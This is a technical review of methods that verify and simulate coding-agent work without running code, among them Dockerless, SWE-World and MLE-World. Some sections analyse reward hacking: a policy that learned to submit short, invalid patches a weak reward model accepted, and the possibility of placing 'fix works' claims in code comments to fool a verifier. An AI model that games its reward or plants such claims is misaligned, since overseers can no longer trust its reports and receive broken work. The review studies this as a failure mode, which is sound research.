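The verifier reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions about where the fix should take effect, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break. For each question, a sub-agent running the same model searches the repository with read-only shell commands and returns a short answer with file names and line numbers. The model then reads the issue, both patches and the answers, and outputs 1 if it judges that the candidate patch solves the issue and 0 if not. The score is computed from the relative probabilities the model assigns to the two tokens, as in SWE-RM.

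One of the paper's examples is a candidate patch for a bug in the colour of an axis label in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The patch passed the tests, but it used a single inline expression where the reference patch introduced a helper variable. The DeepSWE verifier scored it 0.035, while Dockerless gathered evidence on both axis classes the fix had to reach and scored it 0.996.

The sub-agents apparently never see the candidate patch. The prompts Zeng and colleagues published give them only the issue, the reference patch and a question. A developer could therefore gather the evidence once per issue and reuse it for every attempt. But the sub-agents can't investigate anything odd in a particular patch. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that calls `format()`, normally a built-in Python function. The patched file defines its own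 `format()`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes. Their verifier read the patch, searched for the definition and found the problem. Dockerless's sub-agents would have no reason to look up that definition unless the reference patch used the same function.

### Learning from verdicts that match the tests

To train the verifier, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, go through the whole procedure on patches with known test results. They kept an example only if GLM-5's verdict matched the tests. They also removed examples whose searches took fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns, and allowed at most four failing patches for each passing one. The remaining examples covered about 3,700 issues from collections that already had working environments. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to imitate GLM-5's questions, searches and verdicts.

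The filter is meant to select examples of sound reasoning, but it can only check the verdict, which is either 0 or 1, so a guess is often right. Suppose GLM-5 reasons soundly on 60 of 100 patches and guesses on the other 40. The filter keeps the 60 sound examples and about 20 lucky guesses, so about a quarter of the training data contains reasoning that doesn't support its verdict.

Faulty tests cause a different problem. If a faulty test rejects a valid fix, the filter discards the examples in which GLM-5 correctly accepted the fix and keeps those in which it found a reason to reject it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

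### How much the reading adds

Zeng and colleagues compared verifiers on 776 patches, half of them correct. Of these, 500 came from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the AUC for Dockerless, three earlier trained verifiers (SWE-RM was not among those tested) and three general-purpose models that gave a verdict in a single call:

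| Verifier | Sees a reference patch? | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | No | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| R2E-Gym verifier | No | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| DeepSWE verifier | No | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| Dockerless without questions | Yes | 0.783 | – |
| Dockerless | Yes | 0.810 | 0.721 |

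Dockerless leads the best of the earlier trained verifiers by 0.143 on SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison is uneven. The verifier in *R2E-Gym* reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch. Like the other two, it is meant to choose among patches for an issue when no reference patch is available.

Searching the repository accounts for only a small part of the lead. Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.783 with no questions or sub-agents, and searching with four questions added 0.027. Asking more questions didn't help, with an AUC of 0.796 for six and 0.803 for eight. On 500 patches, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so even the gain from four questions could be partly due to chance. The rest of the lead must come from the reference patch, the training data and the underlying model, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

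Ugare and Chandra also found that exploration alone adds little. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a reference patch, the test code and 200 candidate patches, half of them correct. It judged 86% correctly in a single call and 87% when it could explore the repository. Accuracy rose to 93% when it also filled in a template that required it to state what each patch changes and trace every test through both patches before concluding. This took about 38 steps per patch instead of 20. Dockerless's final judge gives its verdict without tracing any tests, which may be one reason its searches help so little.

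### Choosing examples for the policy to imitate

A verifier can also improve a policy without reinforcement learning. The developer collects many rollouts, keeps the best and trains the policy to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 rollouts without working environments, scored each final patch twice with Dockerless, and kept the 4,000 with the highest average scores. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that Dockerless is built on, on different sets of rollouts:

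| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 rollouts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 selected by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 from working environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

The selection matters, since training on all the rollouts brought no improvement, while the Dockerless selection beat a random one of the same size by 2.4 to 3.4 points. It also did about as well as the usual method, in which agents work in full environments and tests filter the results, but that comparison changes both the rollouts and the filter. Measuring how close Dockerless comes to the tests as a filter would have required running the tests on the same 16,000 rollouts.

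A weakness in C and Rust, both compiled languages, doesn't show in the averages. The policy trained on rollouts from working environments resolved 13.3 points more of the C issues and 7.0 points more of the Rust issues than the policy trained on rollouts from the minimal image. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents in working environments learn from compiler errors, which agents in the minimal image don't see. If so, a better verifier wouldn't fix the weakness, because the rollouts would still lack those errors.

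### Dockerless and real tests as rewards

Zeng and colleagues then took the policy fine-tuned on the Dockerless selection and trained it with GRPO three times, using a different reward each time:

| Policy | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before any training | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Starting point for GRPO | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Rewarded by the DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
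| Rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewarded by real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The policy trained with Dockerless finished 0.4 points behind the one trained with tests on SWE-bench Verified, or two issues out of 500, and 1.3 and 0.5 points behind on the other two benchmarks. The policy trained with the DeepSWE verifier didn't improve on its starting point, and finished 1.4, 2.7 and 1.1 points behind the Dockerless policy across the three.

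These results are weaker evidence for Dockerless than they look, because no reward changed the policy much. Training with real tests raised the starting policy's scores by only 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points, so a policy that learned nothing from its reward would also have scored within four points of the test-trained one. Dockerless added 1.4 and 2.3 points on the first two benchmarks and nothing on SWE-bench Pro. Its final policy beats the original Qwen3.5-9B by 2.4, 8.7 and 2.9 points, but most of the gain on Multilingual and all of it on Pro came from fine-tuning. The test-trained policy also practised in working environments, so its small advantage may not come from the reward alone.

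The training was also short, at 50 steps per run, or 25,600 rollouts if each step covered 64 issues with eight attempts at each. Together AI trained DeepSWE with test rewards for 200 steps of 512 rollouts, and its resolve rate rose from 23% to 42%. A policy that changes that much has far more opportunity to find the verifier's errors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that fixed judges accept more failing patches as the coding agent becomes more capable, even when nobody trains the agent against the judge.

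Zeng and colleagues do not report a test for reward hacking. Their final resolve rates come from real tests and did not fall noticeably, so serious overoptimization had not set in by step 50. Dockerless scores the patch without reading the trajectory, which should help in longer runs because the policy can't raise its reward by claiming there that the fix works. Such claims misled the verifier in *R2E-Gym*. The policy could still put them in code comments, which are part of the patch.

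### What a verdict costs

A rollout took 2,308 seconds on average. Computing the reward added between 41 and about 180 seconds, depending on the method, and Dockerless was the slowest. Once the environment existed, running the tests was no slower than running Dockerless. In the break-even formula, s is at least 1 when measured in elapsed time, so a developer who already has working environments would never make up the time spent building Dockerless through faster verdicts.

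Dockerless instead removes the need to build the environments, so it makes most sense for projects where building them is difficult or impossible. Its slower verdict is a minor drawback there, since scoring took only 7.2% of the total time per rollout.

### When there is no reference patch

Every stage of Dockerless uses the reference patch. Reference patches are easy to get when training on past issues, because a project's history contains the accepted fixes even if nobody can get its old versions to run. But Dockerless can't choose among patches for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, which is the main use of best-of-N.

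A reference can also make a verifier too strict, since most issues have more than one valid fix. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) had a language model turn bug reports and reference fixes into rubrics, or lists of requirements for a correct patch. Developers had to revise 44 of the 50 drafts, and part of their job was to remove requirements that only the reference fix would meet. Dockerless has no such human review. The Matplotlib example shows that it can accept a fix written differently from the reference, but that is a single case.

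A model can write the reference instead. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, using 16 attempts per issue by Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing the patch closest to the model-written reference resolved 35.0% of issues, compared with 22.6% for a random choice. A judge that saw only the issue and the patch did better, at 37.1%. The model-written reference may be wrong, and even a good one can lower the scores of correct patches that fix the issue differently.

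A rubric worked better, at 40.6%. A model explores the repository and writes requirements with weights from 1 to 3, and a judge marks each one as met or not. The score is the weighted share of requirements met, so a patch that meets two requirements of weight 3 and misses one of weight 2 scores 6/8 = 0.75. The result fell by 4.0 points when the model wrote the rubric from the issue alone, so repository access helped in this setting, where the verifier had no reference patch. A rubric cost about 25 cents per issue, plus 0.3 cents for each patch scored.

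The rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886, but this isn't directly comparable with Dockerless's 0.810 because AUC depends on the patches tested. The DeepSWE verifier, for example, scored 0.740 in the SWE-RM experiments and 0.667 in the Dockerless experiments.

Gerek and colleagues tested a similar method on patches from 15 coding systems and calculated the AUC within each issue, which matches the comparisons that GRPO makes. The AUC averaged 0.826 over the 400 issues that had both passing and failing patches, although on 9% of those issues the rubric did no better than chance. The model that wrote the rubrics was given only the length of the reference patch, which set the number of requirements, but the rubrics still separated correct patches from failures better when the correct patches resembled the reference (0.872) than when they didn't (0.763). The model may have memorized some of the published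 fixes during training, so withholding the reference doesn't guarantee that a verifier will score unusual solutions fairly.

Both groups used rubrics to rank finished patches. Raghavendra and colleagues leave the use of rubrics as a training reward, including the risk of reward hacking, to future work. A developer who tries it should score every attempt at an issue against the same rubric, because Gerek and colleagues found that writing a new rubric for the same issue changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average. GRPO would treat changes of that size as real differences between the attempts.

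## SWE-World: predicting test results with a language model

With Dockerless, the agent has to write its patch without running the project's code. SWE-World, which Sun and colleagues released in February 2026, lets the agent type any command, and a language model writes the output that the command would probably have produced. When the agent submits its patch, a second model predicts the test results. The agent can work much as it would in a full environment without anyone having to build one.

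### What runs and what the models predict

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in Django. It searches the code with `grep`, opens a file and changes a few lines. These operations need only the project's files, so a plain sandbox actually executes them. The agent then runs `reproduce_issue.py`, a script it wrote to trigger the bug. The script needs libraries that the sandbox doesn't have, so SWE-World passes the command to its transition model. This model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. In one such case from the paper, the prediction matched the real output almost line by line, including the error message.

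After the agent submits a patch, the reward model writes a report of which tests pass and which fail, then gives its verdict.

Both models receive more information than the agent. Their input contains the issue, the agent's current patch, the code that the command would execute, the reference patch, and a short analysis of the bug and its fix that GLM-4.6 wrote in advance. The reward model also receives the tests. Both models are instructed to compare the agent's patch with the reference and to predict the same behaviour if the two are functionally equivalent. SWE-World's predictions therefore depend partly on a comparison with a known fix, as Dockerless's verdicts do.

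### Learning from logged container runs

To collect training data, Sun and colleagues had GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 work in real containers on issues from public collections. Every command that executed code became an example for the transition model, and every final test run became one for the reward model. Failed attempts were as useful as successful ones because the models have to learn to predict failures too. The runs produced 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model, the latter split evenly between passes and failures. The researchers then trained 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of each model.

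The logs record what happened but not why, so Sun and colleagues added the reasoning afterwards. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the input and the true result, and prompted it to derive the result step by step as if the result had not been provided. A language-model judge removed derivations that were invalid or gave the answer away. Sun and colleagues then trained the 72-billion-parameter models and the main reward model to write a derivation before the result.

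This method requires the larger model to explain every test result, even when the input doesn't contain the cause. For example, if a test fails because the container has an old version of a library and the input doesn't mention the version, the larger model has to give another reason for the failure. The smaller model then learns to find faults in correct code. The judge can remove bad explanations, but it will often miss wrong ones that sound plausible. For Dockerless's training data, by contrast, GLM-5 at least had to reach its verdict before the researchers compared it with the test results.

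### How much simulated output costs the agent

Sun and colleagues tested the transition model by having MiniMax-M2.1 work on SWE-bench Verified with command output from different sources. They ran the real tests on every final patch:

| Source of command output | Resolve rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real containers | 68.4% | – |
| Transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% | 8.2 |
| GLM-4.7, without special training | 59.4% | 9.0 |
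| MiniMax-M2.1, without special training | 56.2% | 12.2 |
| Transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% | 13.2 |

The best simulator lowered the agent's score by 8.2 points and was only 0.8 points ahead of GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the logs. The smaller transition model came last, but Sun and colleagues used it in all their training runs because it takes less computation.

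The table lacks a row for an agent that can't run code at all. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured this with other models. MiniMax-M2.5 resolved 80.2% of the same issues when it could run code and 69.5% when it couldn't, a loss of 10.7 points. Two Qwen models lost 10.2 and 14.4 points. The comparison is rough because the model versions and agent software differ from those in Sun and colleagues' test, but simulated output appears to lower an agent's score about as much as having no output. Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out that their agent would have done just as well with neither model.

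Other agents lose much less without code execution. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared commercial agents with and without it on 200 issues and found an average difference of 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. One reason is that the agents' own checks caught few of their mistakes. In 81 to 100% of the failed cases, the patch had passed those checks.

A simulator like SWE-World might still help because it lets the agent follow its usual routine, including commands to run code. Ludwig and colleagues told their agent not to run any code, but it tried to in about a third of its attempts, and they had to discard those attempts.

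The later simulators in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) learned from far more data. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained them on more than 10 million trajectories covering terminals, software projects, web search and four other kinds of environment. GPT-5.2 compared their predictions with the real output and scored them from 0 to 100. On software projects, training raised the smaller model's score from 47.6 to 65.6 and the larger one's from 64.4 to 68.5. GPT-5.4 scored 66.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities that made up the score.

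Predicting output is easier for short programs that don't depend on a large project. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict what their own solutions to programming-contest problems would do when run. Using these predictions to choose and repair solutions worked nearly as well as running the code.

### How often the verdict is right

For the reward model, Sun and colleagues compared predicted verdicts with real test results on patches for SWE-bench Verified. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. The last two columns follow from the other three, which together imply that about 55% of the patches were correct:

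| Model | Accuracy | Precision | TPR (recall) | FPR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Reward model, 32 billion parameters | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Reward model, 72 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The 72-billion-parameter model agrees with the real tests 77.0% of the time, which is modest given that it has access to both the tests and a correct solution. It accepts about 27% of the patches that fail. GLM-4.7 is almost as accurate without any training on test results. Training did make the reward models stricter, which is useful because a policy can exploit false acceptances.

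### Training a policy without containers

Sun and colleagues then trained a policy entirely inside SWE-World. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 attempted issues with simulated output, and the researchers kept 5,700 attempts that the reward model accepted. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training and 52.0% after learning to imitate these attempts. Reinforcement learning with simulated output and predicted verdicts raised the rate to 55.0%. These resolve rates were measured by running real tests in real containers.

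Most of this improvement came from imitating stronger agents, which doesn't require a simulator. Ludwig and colleagues trained the same base model on 300,000 attempts by an agent that couldn't run code, without checking whether the patches worked, and the model reached 57.5%. They used about 50 times as many attempts, so SWE-World may still produce a larger improvement per attempt. Adding 13,000 attempts from real containers raised their model's score to 62.2%, so it could still learn from real execution.

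To compare simulated and real training data, Sun and colleagues had the same agents produce 5,700 attempts with SWE-World and 5,700 with real containers, then trained the same base model on each set. The model trained on simulated data resolved 52.2% of the issues and the one trained on real data resolved 51.4%. The difference is four issues out of 500, so the two sets were about equally good. Training on SWE-World's attempts plus 3,600 of the real ones gave 53.8%, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

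This equality is less surprising given that imitation training teaches the policy to reproduce the agent's thoughts and actions, not the command output, so the policy isn't trained to reproduce the simulator's mistakes. When the simulator gives a wrong error message, the policy learns from a strong agent's response to it, which may still be sensible.

For reinforcement learning, the closest comparison comes from *SWE-Master* (2026), a companion project that started from the same two base models but trained them in real containers. The main settings also match, with 32 issues per update and four attempts at each:

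| Policy | Environment | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | Simulated | 52.0% | 55.0% | 3.0 |
| SWE-Master, 32 billion parameters | Real | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| SWE-World, 4 billion parameters | Simulated | 25.6% | 30.0% | 4.4 |
| SWE-Master, 4 billion parameters | Real | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 |

Simulated training produced somewhat smaller gains at both sizes. SWE-Master's policies started out stronger because they had imitated about ten times as many attempts, so the gains are a better measure of the two environments than the final scores. But the gains are small, and a difference of 0.6 points between them could easily be due to chance.

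During training, attempts grew longer in real containers, probably because the policy learned to test its work more thoroughly, but slightly shorter in SWE-World. Sun and colleagues describe the shorter attempts as more efficient, but a policy may also learn to run fewer checks when their output is unreliable.

### The run that collapsed

In a second reinforcement-learning run, Sun and colleagues used a reward model that gave its report and verdict without reasoning first. After about step 20, the policy's attempts suddenly became much shorter. The policy had learned to submit brief, invalid solutions, which the reward model marked as correct.

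The reward model's accuracy explains why this helped. The researchers trained two versions on 4,000 examples each. The version without written reasoning had an accuracy of 0.578, and the version with it had 0.712. If half of the patches are correct, Youden's J equals twice the accuracy minus one, which gives about 0.16 without reasoning and 0.42 with it.

J is the acceptance rate for correct patches minus the rate for wrong ones, so it is also the expected reward a policy gains by turning a wrong patch into a correct one. Suppose careful debugging raises the chance of a correct patch by 30 percentage points. The expected reward then rises by about 0.13 if J = 0.42, but by about 0.05 if J = 0.16, which is a weak incentive to debug.

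SWE-World's reward rule further discouraged long attempts. An attempt that runs out of turns before the agent submits gets half of the predicted reward, so it can earn at most 0.5, while a quick submission can earn 1. SWE-Master uses the same rule with real tests and its attempts became longer, so the rule doesn't cause a collapse when the verdicts are reliable. It probably made SWE-World's collapse worse once the reward model was accepting bad patches.

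This is a clear case of reward hacking, but we can't tell how much the policy's work deteriorated, because the published curves for the run show the predicted reward and the number of turns, not the real resolve rate. The reward model in the successful run was also trained on 21,000 examples, far more than the 4,000 behind the accuracy figures. If the failed run used a version trained on fewer examples, that could explain part of the difference between the runs.

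### Why a wrong verdict does more damage than wrong output

Written reasoning hardly improved the transition model. It raised the agent's resolve rate with simulated output from 55.2% to 56.0%, which Sun and colleagues decided wasn't worth the extra time on every command. RUC-AIBOX's published collection of the models, *SWE Agent Series*, therefore contains a reasoning reward model and a non-reasoning transition model.

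Sun and colleagues explain that an agent can recover from wrong output. If the transition model predicts the wrong line number in an error message, the agent opens the file, sees that the line is harmless and keeps looking. It may run dozens of commands before it submits, and each gives it another chance to notice a mistake. No later step can correct the verdict, which reduces a whole test report to a single digit, so one misread test can turn a 0 into a 1.

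A wrong reward for one attempt also affects the updates for the other attempts at the same issue, because Sun and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other three attempts from each attempt's reward. If all four patches are wrong and the reward model accepts one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −0.33. The policy then learns to favour the accepted patch over three others that were no worse.

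The policy can also gain more directly from the reward model's errors, because that model's verdict is the reward. A false message from the other model that all tests pass can't raise the reward directly, because the reward model reads the final patch and not the trajectory. The message can only mislead the agent into submitting too early.

All this shows that wrong output is less dangerous, but it can still do harm. The agent lost 8 to 13 points when it had to rely on simulated output, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that a better simulator also improves training. It trained the same policy on simulated office and coding tasks with two different simulators. The specially trained simulator raised the policy's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. A general-purpose model used as the simulator raised the first score only to 66.7 and left the second almost unchanged at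 47.8.

The quality of a simulation also depends on how much information about the environment the simulator is given. The Qwen researchers had to describe the starting state in detail, including the installed programs and the file layout. Otherwise, the predictions became less faithful and the policy learned less. SWE-World has the same problem whenever a command's output depends on a library that isn't in the input.

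*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution by proving that, across a large set of policies, an imperfect simulator will almost unavoidably rank some policy above a better one. Sun and colleagues' successful run may have been too short, or its policy too weak, to find such errors in the transition model.

### Choosing among eight attempts with the answer in hand

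Sun and colleagues reached their highest figure, 68.2%, by having the trained policy make eight attempts at each issue and using the reward model to select one. On the same attempts, the *R2E-Gym* verifier reached 59.4% and a verifier from OpenHands 59.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the lead to the written test report, which makes the reward model work through the tests before deciding.

A simpler explanation is that the reward model, as the paper describes it, had a correct solution in its input when it chose among the eight patches. The other two verifiers are built to work without one. The paper's appendix describes a single input format for the reward model, which includes the reference patch and the required tests. The appendix's settings for choosing among attempts specify the context length and sampling temperature, but don't remove anything from the input.

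The 68.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how well SWE-World would do on a new bug. A new bug has no reference patch, and the tests that define success are usually added with the fix. The relevant result for new bugs is the policy's 55.0% with one attempt, plus whatever a verifier can add without access to the answer. The two older verifiers added between four and five points. To find out what SWE-World's reward model can add, Sun and colleagues would have to repeat the selection without the reference patch, the tests or the analysis based on them.

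The figure is more informative about past issues from projects that won't build, where a developer may have the accepted fix and its tests but be unable to run the tests. The reward model can then pick out good attempts. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 issues from 3,763 projects for this kind of use without building any containers. If the project does build, running the tests is better, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* reduces the overhead by running them without a separate container for each task.

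Averaging three verdicts per patch should separate confident acceptances from doubtful ones, but the appendix gives a sampling temperature of zero, which minimizes variation in a model's answers. The three verdicts will therefore nearly always agree, so most patches score exactly 0 or 1 and the reward model can't rank the ones it accepts. *SWE-Master*, which uses the same selection method, breaks such ties at random, and its policy still went from 61.4% with one attempt to 70.8% with eight. Using the relative probabilities of the two verdict tokens, as SWE-RM does, would give a finer score without extra queries.

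## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

SWE-World saves developers the work of building environments. An agent that writes machine-learning programs usually has a working environment already, but it can't tell how good a program is until the program has trained a model. In 2026, several groups built surrogates for these training runs. They disagree about whether a surrogate should predict everything a program would print or only which of two programs would do better.

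### Why a single step can take hours

Many of these agents build on AIDE, an open-source agent that searches through possible programs for a task. AIDE drafts a few programs, then repeatedly takes one and either fixes an error or makes a change that might improve it. Every program is a complete script that loads the data, trains a model and scores it on validation data held back from training. AIDE needs this score to choose its next step. When time runs out, it submits the predictions of its best program, and the benchmark grades them on a hidden test set.

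Each validation score therefore requires a full training run, which can last hours for a large neural network. Writing a program is much quicker, so an agent can propose far more programs than it can run (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, *AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). On MLE-bench, an agent called ML-Master spends over 86% of its time training models, according to Yang, Liu and Liu in *DSWorld* (2026).

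Much of this time produces nothing. In a set of eight-hour trials by Ko and colleagues, AIDE ran an average of 145 programs per trial. About 84% crashed, 3% hit the time limit and 13% finished cleanly. Most crashes were quick, but the timeouts took up half of the execution time. A surrogate can save time by filtering out programs that would fail or by picking the best of those that would work, and these turn out to be quite different abilities.

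### ForeAgent: asking a language model which program would win

To test whether a language model can pick the better of two programs, Zheng and colleagues collected programs that AIDE and a related agent had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They kept 895 that had run successfully and paired those written for the same task. Removing near-ties left 18,438 pairs with a known winner on the hidden test set.

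The judge reads the task description, both programs and a report on the data. To make the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that prints statistics about the dataset, a person checks that the script ran properly, and GPT-5.1 turns the numbers into prose. According to one such report, only 8.5% of the examples are positive, so plain accuracy would be misleading.

DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the winner 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers varied the input, DeepSeek scored 56.7% from the code alone, 59.0% with the raw statistics and 61.3% with the prose report. A report that didn't belong to the task gave 56.8%, so the improvement came from the information about the data and not just from a longer prompt.

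The judge's accuracy was 61.5%, but running both programs isn't a perfect check either. The program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Validation data is a limited sample, and an agent that keeps choosing programs by their validation scores will favour some that were merely lucky. Running both programs is 22.2 percentage points more accurate than guessing, while the judge is 11.5 points more accurate than guessing and takes only seconds.

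The judge is less useful when it chooses from a larger group. When ranking five programs, DeepSeek put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

ForeAgent is AIDE with this judge added. At each improvement step it writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs and runs only the top one. It ignores verdicts in which the judge's stated confidence is below 0.7. Zheng and colleagues ran ForeAgent and AIDE for 12 hours on five scientific tasks, three times each. ForeAgent reached its peak in about a sixth of the time and beat a 6% higher share of human competitors on average.

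The evidence that ForeAgent searches faster is stronger than the evidence that it gets better results. ForeAgent and AIDE both beat every human competitor on a vaccine task. On an iceberg-detection task, ForeAgent beat 53.1% of human competitors and AIDE beat 47.5%, but the standard deviation across runs was more than 13 percentage points for both agents. ForeAgent did slightly worse than AIDE on a task about ventilator pressure.

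### MLE-World: predicting what a program would print

MLE-World, which Ko and colleagues released in October 2026, predicts a program's full terminal output. This output can show the agent why a program would fail, information that is missing when a judge only picks the better program. Like SWE-World's transition model, MLE-World is a learned simulator, but it simulates a whole program at once instead of a single command.

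MLE-World is a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, trained further on 497,056 logged executions. About 59% of the logged programs had crashed or timed out. The model is given the program, the installed libraries with their versions, a summary of the data files and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, or that there will be none. It then predicts the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program will produce a submission file.

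Ko and colleagues tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. They compared it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, and with simply copying the record of the most similar program in the logs:

| Correct predictions | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Most similar logged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error, or none | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
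| Validation score, within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

A language model judges whether the predicted and real error messages would lead an agent to the same repair, so the terminal output doesn't have to match word for word. If both outputs show a successful run, their validation scores must be within 15% of each other. The model's judgments matched human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases.

Much of MLE-World's success in the last row of the table comes from predicting scores that are normal for the task, since copying a score from the logs is right 55.6% of the time. A prediction within 5% may be too rough to choose between two good programs, whose scores often differ by less than that.

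MLE-World does worst on timeouts, where only 46.1% of outputs match. To predict a timeout, it has to estimate the running time from the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of passes through it. These errors matter because timeouts waste the most time.

MLE-World is also much less accurate on tasks that were not in its training data. On 300 programs from three such tasks, 53.3% of its outputs matched, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its lead shrank from 37 points to 11, and DeepSeek was slightly better at naming the type of error. Most of these programs failed, so the test shows little about how well MLE-World predicts scores on new tasks. A developer with a new task will probably need to collect logs for it first.

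### Choosing which programs to run for real

In the agent built by Ko and colleagues, MLE-World predicts the output of four candidate programs at each step. The agent then chooses one program using one of five search methods. The simplest picks the program with the best predicted score. Another revises a single program several times, reading the predicted output after each attempt. A third, called Fusion, merges the four candidates into a new program.

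A confidence gate then determines whether to run the chosen program. The confidence is the probability that MLE-World assigns to its most likely type of outcome. If it gives "no error" a probability of 0.62 and spreads the rest over 81 types of error, its confidence is 0.62.

The gate uses separate thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures because the runs differ so much in length. Programs that MLE-World expects to succeed run for a median of 115 seconds, while those it expects to fail usually crash after about 3 seconds. Running a doubtful failure therefore costs very little and gives the agent the exact error message. Ko and colleagues estimated the trade-off on the held-out programs:

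| Predicted outcome | Threshold | Execution time skipped | Wrong predictions among skipped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 67.7% | 15.5% |
| Success | 0.50 | 99.6% | 17.8% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 55.9% | 15.0% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 87.7% | 19.9% |

The thresholds were 0.50 for successes and 0.56 or 0.83 for failures, depending on the search method. Two rules override them. The agent never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out, and it always runs one whose predicted score would be a new best, because it can only submit a program with a verified score.

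At a threshold of 0.50, the gate saves nearly all of the time it would take to run predicted successes. Confidence therefore has almost no effect on which of them the agent checks. Most checks come from the rule that the agent runs a program predicted to set a new record, which targets the predictions that matter most. This rule can catch a program that MLE-World scores too high but not one that it scores too low, because the agent never runs the second kind.

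In the main experiment, each agent had 12 hours per task, and every setting ran three times on each of the 17 tasks. Without a gate, agents guided by MLE-World spent 7.8 to 8.9 hours executing programs. The gate cut this by 30 to 40%, to between 4.8 and 6.2 hours. Submission quality didn't drop noticeably. On average, submissions beat 48 to 55% of human entries with the gate and 47 to 52% without it, compared with 45% for AIDE alone.

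AIDE was at a disadvantage in this comparison because MLE-World had learned from half a million runs on the same 17 tasks. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a version of AIDE with access to the logs of those runs.

They did test whether confidence is a better guide than chance. In eight-hour trials with the simplest search method, they replaced the confidence threshold with a random gate that ran half of the programs. The rules about timeouts and new records stayed in place:

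| Gate | Hours of execution per trial | Human entries beaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | 39.5% |
| Random | 5.54 | 47.4% |
| Confidence | 4.49 | 47.2% |

The confidence gate used 19% less execution time than the random gate and got about the same result. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that the savings depend on which runs the gate skips, not only on how many. But they set the random gate to skip half the runs, so the confidence gate may have saved time by skipping more. A random gate that ran only a third of the programs might have saved as much time.

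Random skipping also matched the confidence gate on quality, and both did better than no gate. Skipping runs lets the agent take more steps in the same time, which may matter more than which runs it skips. But the random trials used different random seeds from the others, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

These agents' results vary a great deal from run to run. When the researchers tuned the thresholds with one run per task, the method that repeatedly revises a program beat 20.9% of human entries at a failure threshold of 0.83 and 47.2% at 0.56. The threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

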